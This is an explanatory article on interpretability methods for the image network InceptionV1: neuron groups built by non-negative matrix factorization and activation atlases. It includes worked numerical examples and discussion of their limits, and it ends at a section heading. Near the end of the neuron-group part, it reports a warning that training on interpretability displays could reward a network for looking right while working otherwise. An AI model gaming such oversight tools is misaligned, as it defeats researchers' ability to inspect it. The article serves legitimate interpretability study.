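# Neuron groups and activation atlases: matrix factorization and averaged activations in the Distill interpretability articles of 2018 and 2019

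## The network, its neurons and the tools for looking inside it

Neuron groups and activation atlases are two ways of picturing what happens inside a neural network that recognises images. Both are tools for interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and how it arrives at its answers. They appeared in *Distill*, an online journal of machine learning research. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) introduced neuron groups, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduced atlases. A neuron group is a set of neurons that fire together in one image. An activation atlas is a map made of small pictures, each showing the activity of a whole layer of neurons, averaged over many similar image patches.

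Most earlier work studied neurons one at a time. That is simpler, but a network uses many neurons at once, and some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Both methods instead study combinations of neurons, and researchers have since kept returning to the question of what they gain and what they miss by doing so.

### A layer as a cube of numbers

Both articles examine the same network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it for that year's ImageNet competition and describe it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. Programs in the competition had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, and InceptionV1 won the classification task. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers of learned weights. Most of these layers are grouped into nine blocks, which the *Distill*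 articles treat as the layers and name mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Each block runs several sets of small filters side by side over the output of the block before it and stacks the results.

Each filter in the stack detects one learned pattern, and the network runs every detector at every position of the image. A layer's response to a photograph is therefore a cube of numbers, with two axes for position (height and width) and a third for the detectors, or channels. Each number, called an activation, measures how strongly one detector fires at one position. In mixed4d the cube is 14 × 14 × 528, which makes 103,488 activations for a single photograph. The grid gets coarser and the number of detectors grows through the network, from 28 × 28 × 256 in mixed3a to 7 × 7 × 1,024 in mixed5b. The network replaces every negative value with zero, so the activations can be used in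 non-negative matrix factorization, the technique behind neuron groups, which requires input without negative numbers.

There are three natural ways to cut the cube. A single cell gives the activation of one detector at one position. A column gives the activations of all 528 detectors at one position, and so everything the layer registers in one patch of the image. A flat sheet gives the activations of one detector at all 196 positions, which form a rough heat map of where its pattern occurs. The column mixes together everything present at its position, and the sheet leaves out whatever other detectors fired at the same positions. Reading every cell separately would avoid both problems, but there are about a hundred thousand cells, too many for a person to read.

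Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole detector, while others call the detector a channel and use "neuron" for one position in its map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* follows the second usage, so it counts neurons in the tens of thousands and channels in the hundreds. The Circuits articles, a series that began in 2020, follow the first, and Distill's page for the series gives InceptionV1 around 10,000 neurons. From here on, "neuron" means the whole detector, run at every position, and "a neuron at one position" means a single cell of the cube.

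### Activation vectors and directions

The column of activations at one position, written as a list, is called an activation vector. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one that responds to fur and one that responds to floppy ears. If the first has an activation of 3 and the second an activation of 4 at some position in a photograph of a dog, the activation vector there is (3, 4), a point on a plane with fur along one axis and floppy ears along the other.

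A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation vector contains by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For the activation vector (3, 4), the direction (1, 0), which is the fur neuron alone, gives 3. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two neurons and gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction (0.8, −0.6), something like "fur without floppy ears", gives 0. The arithmetic is the same in mixed4d, where each vector has 528 entries.

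A single neuron is thus a special case, a direction with only one non-zero weight. An activation vector can also serve as a direction. For example, (3, 4) points the same way as (0.6, 0.8) but is longer. Any method that works on directions therefore also works on a layer's actual response to an image patch, and activation grids and atlases both use this.

### Making a picture of a neuron

Feature visualization represents a neuron or a direction as an image. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who proposed understanding a unit by finding the input that activates it most. Both *Distill* methods use the version from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

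The process starts from an image x of random noise and a number f(x) to make as large as possible. For a whole neuron, f is its average activation across all positions; for a direction, it is the dot product of that direction with the activation vector. The network's weights stay fixed. A computer works out the gradient, meaning how much a slight change to each pixel would raise f, and moves the image a small step that way. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

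$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where η sets the step size. After many repetitions the image reaches a peak of f, though there may be higher peaks elsewhere.

The method mostly fails in this bare form. The image fills with fine, meaningless noise that the network happens to respond to strongly, closely related to the adversarial examples that people construct to fool classifiers. The method therefore needs some form of regularization, a constraint that pushes the image towards something more natural. One family of constraints penalises fine detail, but this also weakens real edges. Another uses a second network that has learned what photographs look like, which produces the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which parts came from the network under study. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mainly used a third approach, in which they shifted, rescaled and rotated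 the image slightly at random at each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. They also reduced the noise by representing the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels.

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimizing an image to excite a neuron separates what causes the neuron to fire from what merely tends to appear alongside it, which searching ImageNet for photographs that excite the neuron does not. A single optimized image can still mislead. One for unit 143 of mixed4a shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Optimizing several images together and rewarding them for differing produced some without eyes, but all shared a fur texture. The photographs that excited the unit included one of a spoon with much the same texture and colour as dog fur.

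Later tests make the case for these pictures look weaker than it did in 2017. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would excite it. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures as references and 92% with ordinary photographs, against 50% by chance. The synthetic pictures therefore helped, but ordinary photographs helped more, at least in this task, where one of the two photographs to choose between activated the neuron very strongly and the other very weakly.

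Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, fed visualizations of InceptionV1's output classes back into the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a visualization and a photograph of the same class were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of two different classes. They also proved that one can infer very little about how a unit responds to other inputs from the input that excites it most, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. They recommend using visualizations to explore and other methods to confirm. The experiment covered only output classes, so it bears less directly on neurons in the middle of the network, but the proof applies to any unit or direction.

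### Attribution

Attribution estimates how much a neuron mattered for the network's answer, which a picture of the neuron does not show. Both *Distill* articles use a simple version, which multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the output would increase with that activation. The output is usually a logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

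In the earlier two-neuron layer, the fur neuron has an activation of 3 and the floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4. If one extra unit of floppy ear would add 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and one extra unit of fur would subtract 0.2, the ear neuron's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the fur neuron's is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. The attribution for the whole position is their sum, 1.4. This sum is the dot product of the activation vector with the gradient, so the same rule covers single neurons, positions and combinations of neurons.

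The rule treats the rest of the network as linear, which it generally is not. If the Labrador score stopped rising once the ear neuron passed 3, the gradient at 4 would be zero and so would the attribution, although silencing the neuron would lower the score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* concedes that many attribution methods are unreliable and that there may not yet be a right one, but it considers the estimate most trustworthy between neighbouring layers, where the relation is close to linear. The relation is exactly linear from mixed5b, the last block, to the class scores. Attributions from mixed3a warrant more caution because they pass through most of the network.

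### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

Activations are unreadable by themselves. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), announcing the article in a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, write that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is not much help even to an expert. To make activations easier to read, a semantic dictionary pairs each one with a feature visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs by activation strength. When a reader points at a dog's head in a photograph, a short row of pictures appears, perhaps showing a floppy ear, a snout and some fur.

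The authors prefer pictures to words because words blur the distinctions between similar neurons. InceptionV1, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. The article acknowledges that the dictionary assumes that a neuron means roughly the same thing from one image to the next and that its picture shows that meaning. If either assumption fails for a neuron, one can in principle build the dictionary from other directions in activation space.

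An activation grid contains one picture for each position in a layer, arranged in the shape of the original image. Each picture represents the direction of the activation vector at that position. The grid for mixed4d has 196 pictures. Vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), would produce the same picture, so the article also scales each cell by the length of its vector to show how strongly the layer responded there. Grids show edges in early layers and parts of objects by mixed4d.

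*Activation Grids*, the code notebook that goes with the article, keeps neighbouring pictures in the grid consistent. If the computer drew each picture separately, neighbouring cells might show dog snouts facing opposite ways. The code lets similar positions share part of their image, and uses a small matrix factorization with six groups to decide which positions are similar. Even a consistent grid has the same weakness as any column through the cube. If a patch contains an ear, fur and grass, one picture represents all three, and it is hard to tell which neurons contributed what.

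### How far single neurons had taken researchers by 2017

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows images for every neuron from mixed3a to mixed5b and comments on each layer. The early layers contain textures. Mixed4c, which the authors recommend as the best place to start, has neurons for palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes. From mixed4d on, some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In mixed4e these things usually still look alike, as with a neuron that responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes. By mixed5b the images are "mostly nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also noted that the share of neurons responding to unrelated things grows with depth.

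Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example is unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that the unit is not detecting something cats and cars share, because its visualizations contain both whiskers and furry legs and shiny car fronts. They attribute many such cases to superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives another example, a neuron in a slightly different version of the network that fires for dog noses and metal poles.

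The 2017 article concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" and also examined combinations of them. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked meaningful too, but less often than single neurons did, so the neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes. The layer has infinitely many directions, however, and the authors wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Matrix factorization and averaged activations are two ways to select them.

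The 2018 article chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons its authors could not explain. Finding meaningful neurons in it is therefore weak evidence that other networks have them.

### Chronology, 2017 to 2020

The same few people wrote most of this work, first at Google and then increasingly at OpenAI. While they were studying combinations of neurons, they were also interested in single ones. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, before the atlases came out.

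- 7 November 2017: Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, at Google, publish *Feature Visualization*.
- 6 March 2018: Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five co-authors publish *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Google Brain releases the code as a library called Lucid.
- 6 March 2019: Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson, at Google, publish the activation atlas with Schubert and Olah, who according to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* are by then at OpenAI.
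- 2019: Olah presents the ideas behind the Circuits articles in a keynote talk at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI.
- 10 March 2020: Olah and colleagues, all six of them at OpenAI, publish *Zoom In*, the first of the Circuits articles.

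## Grouping neurons in a single image by matrix factorization

A layer has infinitely many directions, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* picks out a few of them by finding which neurons fire together in one photograph. The idea arose because the article's other ways of looking inside InceptionV1 each showed the reader either too much or too little.

One of these displays computes the attribution from each position in a layer to all 1,000 classes, reduces the result to a colour and lays the colours over the activation grid. A reader who points at a patch of the photograph sees which classes it supports, but not which of the many things the layer detected there are responsible. Another display lists the neurons that contributed most to a class, each with its picture, and pointing at one shows a heat map of where it fired. But the list has a long tail of neurons with slight effects,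 and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" estimates that going through it would take hours.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" aims to make its display "human scale". It argues that a better way to divide the activations probably exists, because many neurons and positions activate together and make most sense as one unit, while others hardly activate and can be left out of a summary.

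The article raises polysemantic neurons as a separate concern only near its end, in a discussion of trust. A notebook in Lucid, the article's code library, comes closer to connecting them with neuron groups. It suggests that groups may work better than single neurons in networks whose concepts are more entangled or less aligned with the neurons.

### From a cube to two small matrices

The first step is to flatten the cube. Writing the activation vectors of mixed4d one below another gives a matrix A with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each neuron. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices, W and H, whose product comes as close to A as possible:

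$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0}\ \sum_{p,j} \bigl(A_{pj} - (WH)_{pj}\bigr)^2$$

Here p runs over positions and j over neurons. The user chooses the number of groups, r. W has 196 rows and r columns, H has r rows and 528 columns, and neither may contain a negative number. The product rebuilds the activation of neuron j at position p by adding up what each group k contributes:

$$(WH)_{pj} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{pk} H_{kj}$$

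Each column of W holds one number per position. Reshaped into a 14 × 14 square, it becomes the group's spatial factor, a heat map of where the group is active. Each row of H holds one number per neuron, which measures how much that neuron belongs to the group. This row is the channel factor, a direction in the layer, so feature visualization can turn it into a picture. Each neuron group consists of one heat map and one picture.

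Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied the same procedure to other image networks, mostly to sets of several images at once. They call the flattened matrix a "bag of features" because shuffling its rows would leave the factorization the same, apart from shuffling the heat maps to match. The method has no information about which positions are neighbours, so if a heat map forms a compact patch over a dog's head, the compactness comes from the activations. That is mildly reassuring, although neighbouring positions in a layer respond to overlapping parts of the photograph and would have similar activations anyway.

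### A factorization small enough to do by hand

Suppose a layer has three neurons and a photograph has four positions. One neuron responds to floppy ears, one to fine, hair-like texture and one to grass. At the four positions their activations are (2, 2, 0), (4, 4, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3). Two groups rebuild this matrix exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\4&4&0\\0&1&3\\2&3&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

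We can call (1, 1, 0) the dog group, because it combines ears and texture, and (0, 1, 3) the grass group, because it combines a lot of grass with a little texture. The left-hand matrix gives the strength of each group at each position. The dog group has strengths 2, 4 and 2 at positions 1, 2 and 4, and the grass group has strength 1 at positions 3 and 4. Position 4, perhaps at the edge of the dog, contains both groups: 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 3).

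The texture neuron belongs to both groups. Its activation at position 4 is 3, and the factorization assigns 2 of that to the dog and 1 to the grass. A method that sorted each neuron into a single group could not split the activation this way, and neither could a list of neurons ranked by strength. The split is useful when a neuron responds to several things, because the other neurons firing at the same positions help show which of those things it is responding to there.

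### Why the groups come out as parts

The usual way to break a matrix into a few pieces is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the r perpendicular directions that rebuild the matrix with the least squared error. PCA allows negative numbers, and Collins and colleagues argue that this makes its components hard to interpret, because positive and negative entries cancel when the components are added.

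For the small example, PCA produces two components, approximately (0.62, 0.72, 0.31) and (0.38, 0.07, −0.92). This is PCA in the form Collins and colleagues give, which does not subtract the averages first. These components also rebuild the matrix exactly. Position 1, which contains only dog, becomes 2.68 times the first component plus 0.91 times the second. The first component adds 2.68 × 0.31, or about 0.8, to the grass neuron, whose activation at that position is zero, so the second component has to cancel it. Neither component corresponds to the dog or to the grass. The first is a blend of everything in the photograph, and the second is a contrast, dog minus grass.

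In NMF, a group that is active at a position adds activation to every neuron that belongs to it, and no other group can subtract the excess. Because the grass neuron is silent at position 1, an exact factorization must give the grass group a strength of zero there. Each zero in the activations forces zeros in the factors, so the groups tend to become separate parts that add up to the whole. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the method's popularity to a 1999 experiment on photographs of faces, in which the components were noses, ears and eyes. Fu, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,232 photographs and 49 components and also obtained parts of faces.

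PCA has the smallest error possible for a given number of components, so NMF, with its non-negativity constraint, can at best equal it and will usually do worse on real activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses NMF anyway, reporting from experience that the groups from NMF "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without the constraint. The article gives no measurement to support the comparison. The argument from cancelling is a good reason to expect such a difference, but it does not show how large the difference is in mixed4d.

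### How a computer finds the groups

For the toy matrix one can find the groups by inspection. For a matrix with 528 columns a computer starts from a guess and improves it. The best-known rules for doing so come from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. Starting from positive numbers in W and H, the computer alternates between two updates:

$$H_{kj} \leftarrow H_{kj}\,\frac{(W^{\top}A)_{kj}}{(W^{\top}WH)_{kj}}, \qquad W_{pk} \leftarrow W_{pk}\,\frac{(AH^{\top})_{pk}}{(WHH^{\top})_{pk}}$$

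Each fraction has the real activations on top and the rebuilt ones underneath. If the current guess rebuilds too little, the fraction is above 1 and the entry grows. The entry shrinks if the guess rebuilds too much, and stays the same if the fit is perfect, since the fraction is then 1. The updates only multiply non-negative numbers, so the entries stay non-negative without any further step.

At position 4 of the example, the activations are (2, 3, 3). If the groups are already correct and both strengths start at 1, the rebuilt activations are (1, 2, 3), with a squared error of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. For the dog group, the dot product with the real activations is 2 + 3 = 5 and with the rebuilt ones 1 + 2 = 3, so its strength becomes 1 × 5/3 ≈ 1.67. For the grass group, the dot products are 12 and 11, so its strength becomes 1 × 12/11 ≈ 1.09. The squared error falls to about 0.24. Another update gives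 strengths of 1.88 and 1.04, close to the correct values of 2 and 1.

Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error and that the error stops changing only at a stationary point, where no small adjustment gives an immediate improvement. This doesn't guarantee the best factorization. If either W or H is fixed, the error has a single valley as a function of the other. When both vary, there may be many valleys, and the starting guess influences which one the updates reach. Lee and Seung considered it unrealistic to expect any algorithm to find the deepest one.

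The code published with the Distill article may not have used these rules. It passes the matrix to scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, through a small wrapper called ChannelReducer. According to the documentation of Lucent, a later adaptation of the same tools, the wrapper saves "annoying reshaping". According to scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, the library has two solvers for NMF, one based on multiplicative updates and one that adjusts the entries in turn. The two can reach different minima even when they minimize the same error, and the starting values greatly affect the result. For example, in the multiplicative solver, an entry that starts at zero stays at zero.

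### When the groups are not unique

A bad starting guess can produce a poor fit, which shows up in the error. A harder problem is that several sets of groups may fit equally well. Fu and colleagues explain that if W and H could contain any numbers, replacing W by WQ and H by Q⁻¹H, for any invertible matrix Q, would mix the groups without changing the product. Requiring W and H to have no negative entries rules out most of these mixtures, but not always all of them.

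Some of the remaining freedom is harmless. The groups have no natural order, and one can double a group's heat map and halve its channel factor without changing their product. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives an exact test for whether the groups are otherwise unique when two groups rebuild a matrix perfectly. They are unique if and only if each group is active at a position where the other is not and includes a neuron that the other does not. The toy example passes because position 1 contains only dog, position 3 contains only grass, the ear neuron belongs only to the dog group, and the grass neuron belongs only to the grass group.

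If we crop the photograph to remove position 3, the patch of pure grass, the remaining rows are (2, 2, 0), (4, 4, 0) and (2, 3, 3), and grass occurs only together with dog. The original groups still fit, but the grass group could also be (1, 2, 3), with position 4 equal to one part dog and one part of this new group, or (2, 3, 3), with no separate dog at position 4. All of these have zero error, as do the mixtures in between. One would give a picture of grass and another a picture of a dog on grass, and nothing in the activations favors either one.

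A missing neuron causes the same problem. Without the ear neuron, the four positions have activations of (2, 0), (4, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 3) for texture and grass. The groups (1, 0) and (1, 3) fit these exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 3), which keep the two neurons separate. The activations therefore no longer determine whether texture belongs with grass.

For three or more groups there is no equally simple test. Gillis and Rajkó describe a sufficient condition for uniqueness called separability, under which every group has at least one position and at least one neuron that no other group shares. Researchers who analyse satellite images had long relied on the first half of this condition. They treat the light from each pixel as a mixture of materials on the ground, and look for "pure pixels" that contain only one. Gillis and Rajkó write that most data sets do not satisfy the full condition.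 A weaker condition also guarantees uniqueness, but checking it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is efficient for every matrix.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two methods that each extracted five topics from 1,683 news articles. A classic method with no known guarantee of uniqueness scattered words about a White House scandal across several topics. A second method, which is guaranteed to give a unique solution under mild conditions, found topics that matched five distinct news stories. The methods also use different algorithms, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the guarantee's effect.

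These theorems concern matrices that the groups rebuild exactly, and six groups will not exactly rebuild a 196 × 528 matrix of real activations. The theorems still indicate where to be careful. A dog's collar appears only on the dog's neck, so one photograph may not be enough to separate the two, and a group that combines them reflects the photograph as much as the network. A simple precaution would be to repeat the factorization from several starting points and keep only the groups that appear every time. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does not report doing this.

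### Six groups for a dog and a cat

The *Neuron Groups* notebook in Lucid applies the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat. It runs InceptionV1 on the photograph and factorizes the activations of mixed4d into six groups. It orders the groups from left to right by where their heat maps peak, and produces an 80-pixel-wide feature visualization from each group's channel factor. The display puts the photograph beside a coloured map of all six heat maps, with the six visualizations in a row below. When the reader points at a visualization, only that group's region stays lit.

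The factorization reduces the layer's 103,488 activations for the photograph to 4,344 numbers, about one twenty-fourth as many. The six heat maps contain 6 × 196 = 1,176 of these numbers, and the six channel factors contain the other 6 × 528 = 3,168. A reader needs to look at only six pictures and six regions.

Brightness can be compared within a single heat map, but not reliably between groups. The code scales all six heat maps by a common factor, but NMF does not fix how magnitude is divided between a group's heat map and its channel factor. A brighter region therefore does not necessarily mean that its group accounts for more of the layer's activity.

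The notebook also estimates how much each group contributed to the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It multiplies the group's heat map by its channel factor, which gives the group's own share of every activation in the layer. It then multiplies each of these shares by the gradient of the class score and adds up the results:

$$\text{attribution of group } k = \sum_{p,j} W_{pk}\, H_{kj}\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{pj}}$$

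where s is the logit for the class.

In the small example, suppose that one more unit of activation at any position would raise the Labrador score by 0.5 for the ear neuron, raise it by 0.1 for the texture neuron and lower it by 0.2 for the grass neuron. The dog group has a total strength of 8 over the four positions, and each unit changes the score by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so its attribution is 4.8. The grass group has a total strength of 2, and each unit changes the score by 0.1 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.5, so its attribution is −1. The two attributions sum to 3.8, as do those of the three separate neurons, which are 4, 1 and −1.2. The texture neuron's attribution of 1 is split between the groups, with 0.8 going to the dog group and 0.2 to the grass group.

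For the real photograph, the notebook prints the following attributions. The last column is the dog score minus the cat score, calculated before rounding.

| Group, from left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

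The difference matters because the network turns scores into probabilities by comparing them, so raising both scores equally does not change the choice between dog and cat. Groups 1 and 2, on the left, strongly favour the Labrador, and groups 5 and 6, on the right, favour the cat. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, so it hardly affects the choice. Group 3 counts against both classes but more heavily against the cat, so on balance it helps the dog, even though a list of the groups that support "Labrador retriever" would not include it.

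These numbers are rough because the estimate treats the three blocks of the network between mixed4d and the class scores as linear. One of the steps in between is max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, so the whole gradient goes to that activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the resulting gradients as noisy, with checkerboard patterns, and for its displays by position it smooths them by sharing the gradient among all the activations in the patch. The notebook has a setting for such a correction, but it is off in this example. Summing over a whole group should average out some of the noise, but it is hard to know how much without running both versions.

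The attributions also cover only the part of the activations that the six groups reconstruct. The remainder has its own attribution, which may be large even if the remainder is small. NMF minimizes squared error in the activations, so it prioritizes large ones. A neuron with an activation of only 0.1 would add 3 to the score if its gradient were 30, but leaving it out would add little to the squared error. The notebook doesn't print the size of the remainder or its attribution.

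### Choosing what the groups should describe

One answer to this problem is to factorize something other than the activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that the way to divide a layer should depend on what the reader wants to find out, and it offers three targets for the factorization.

Factorizing the activations gives groups that describe what the network detected, while factorizing the gradients gives groups that describe what would change its answer, and factorizing the attributions gives groups that describe what produced the answer it gave. These groups can differ a good deal. If the dog is standing on a large lawn, and the grass neurons fire strongly but have no effect on the Labrador score, they would dominate a factorization of the activations and be absent from the other two. A neuron for cat whiskers that does not fire in this photograph has zero activation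 and therefore zero attribution. But if its firing would sharply lower the Labrador score, its gradient is large, and it would show up in a factorization of the gradients.

The published groups were made by factorizing activations, which is practical because activations are never negative. Gradients and attributions can have either sign, so NMF does not apply to them directly. Standard software also minimizes the squared error of whatever matrix it receives. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" notes that one can work around this limit by manipulating the matrix first or by writing a custom optimizer, which could also balance several targets. Researchers later factorized attributions in a study of a game-playing agent.

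The choice also affects what a good fit means. Groups that rebuild 95% of a layer's activity might account for nearly all of the network's decision or rather little of it, depending on how much the decision relies on the remaining 5%. Groups built from attributions address this problem directly, but they have every weakness of the attribution method and describe the network only with respect to the chosen class.

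### Making groups fit together across layers

NMF factorizes each layer separately, so the groups in mixed4a and mixed4d may each make sense but not correspond to each other. The fur group in the earlier layer, for example, may feed a little into every group in the later one. The authors wanted groups that build on each other, with fur and ears in one layer combining into a dog's head in the next. One of them, Ian Johnson, built a Sankey diagram for this, in which bands connect the groups in one layer to those in another.

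The method for making an earlier layer compatible with N groups already found in a later one starts by computing the attribution from each neuron at each position to each of the N groups. It then splits every activation in the earlier layer into N parts, in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions. This makes the matrix N times as wide, with N copies of each neuron. NMF factorizes the wider matrix, and adding the copies back together in each channel factor gives groups for the original neurons.

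Suppose the later layer has a group for dog heads and a group for lawns. The texture neuron fires with a strength of 4 on both the dog and the grass. On the dog, its attributions to the two groups are 3 and 1, so its activation splits into 3 and 1. On the grass, its attributions are 0.5 and 1.5, so its activation splits into 1 and 3. The split distinguishes the neuron's otherwise identical activations at the two positions, which makes NMF more likely to put its firing on the dog in one group and its firing on the grass in another.

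Using absolute values is a weak point. If the neuron suppressed the lawn group, with an attribution of −1.5 instead of 1.5, the split would be the same. A group in the earlier layer could therefore mix neurons that support a later group with neurons that suppress it. The authors were "not confident it's the best formalization" and wrote that they would not be surprised if later work replaced it.

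### What a reader gives up

The article acknowledges that all grouping loses information. It argues that matrix factorization offers a better tradeoff between brevity and information loss than dividing the cube by position or by neuron, because an algorithm can optimize the groups for a stated purpose. This seems right, at least in that NMF can keep some of the detail that each of those divisions discards.

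A more serious drawback is that the groups belong to a single image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that reusing them on another image would not be effective and that each image needs its own set. Group 2 in the photograph of the dog and cat, for example, has no fixed counterpart in a photograph of two dogs. A single neuron can be messy, but it is the same neuron in every photograph, so researchers can collect thousands of examples of its firing, test it and compare notes. They cannot do this with a group that exists for only one image. The article mentions work on directions that are meaningful across all images and suggests that these would be especially useful for studying several examples together or for comparing networks. Researchers can get such directions by factorizing many images at once, or by factorizing the network's weights, which do not change between images.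 *Visualizing Weights*, one of the Circuits articles, later applied several methods from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* to weights.

The user must also choose the number of groups, which determines how finely the method divides the scene. The notebook uses six for the dog and cat and five for a photograph of flowers, with no explanation for either choice. Collins and colleagues obtained a map of most of a gymnast's body with one group, and separate groups for the arms and the legs with three. Neither result is wrong. Six groups don't show that the network divides the scene into six things, because the programmer chose that number. The error of the fit is of limited help in choosing, since the best possible error can only stay the same or fall as the number of groups grows.

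It is also uncertain whether the groups help people understand the network. The evidence that they are meaningful is the authors' experience with one network, InceptionV1, which they chose because its individual neurons were unusually meaningful. The article reports no experiment in which people used the groups to predict what InceptionV1 would do, and it doesn't compare the groups with a simpler summary, such as a list of the six most active neurons. Such a list might work nearly as well in a network whose neurons are so clear.

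### The authors' own doubts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls its interfaces speculative and devotes a section to whether they should be trusted. One of the section's two main concerns is whether neurons have the consistent meanings that semantic dictionaries assume. The article cites its authors' earlier checks on InceptionV1, but concedes that adversarial examples can fool individual detectors just as they fool whole networks. It argues that thinking of a neuron as a detector can be useful even if the neuron makes mistakes, and that the mistakes can themselves be interesting.

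This concern is slightly different for neuron groups, because each group is used in only one image and doesn't have to mean the same thing in others. But the group's picture is optimized without using the photograph, so it may not resemble what activated the group on the dog's ear. Comparing the picture with the highlighted region of the photograph gives a partial check.

The other concern is attribution. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" raises the possibility that the whole idea may be flawed, because an output can depend on several neurons jointly in a way that no division of credit captures. Suppose a score is the product of an ear activation of 2 and a snout activation of 3, so that the score is 6. If the ear is raised from zero first, the score stays at zero until the snout rises, so all 6 points seem to come from the snout. In the opposite order, they all seem to come from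 the ear. The article calls this path dependence. Activation times gradient gives each neuron 6 points, for a total of 12, twice the actual score. The article takes the view that path dependence does not dominate in practice, even between layers that are further apart. It reports from experience that attributions from high-level features to the output are much more consistent than attributions to the pixels of the input. As with the meaningfulness of the groups, experience is the evidence for longer distances, including the one from mixed4d to the class scores.

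The article proposes judging displays of this kind by whether they lead people to false conclusions about the network, and it acknowledges that its own interfaces have room to improve by that standard. It also warns that if people trained networks using feedback on how their inner workings look in such a display, the training might reward a network for looking right in the display while it worked in some other way.

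## How an activation atlas is built

Neuron groups describe a single photograph, so each new photograph needs its own groups. Activation grids also describe only one photograph at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* aims to give an overview of how a layer responds across a million images.

An activation atlas shows combinations of neurons that often fire together. Pictures of every neuron in the layer would also give an overview of sorts, but "Activation Atlas" argues that a network rarely uses its neurons in isolation. It compares neurons to letters. The 26 letters are enough to spell anything in English, but a list of common words shows more of what English can express. In this comparison, an atlas is the list of words. The article isn't entirely consistent, since its conclusion calls the atlas itself an "alphabet for images".

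Some support for the premise comes from much smaller networks. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. Gilboa and Gur-Ari compared pictures of single neurons with the pictures in an atlas, judging by eye. In the narrow network, both kinds of picture looked about equally like digits. In the wide network, the pictures of single neurons were unreadable, but the atlas still showed digits and separated fours with a closed top from other fours. If the result holds more generally, the need for an atlas depends on the network, and one would not expect it to be greatest for InceptionV1, whose neurons are unusually readable.

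### The forerunner: maps of photographs

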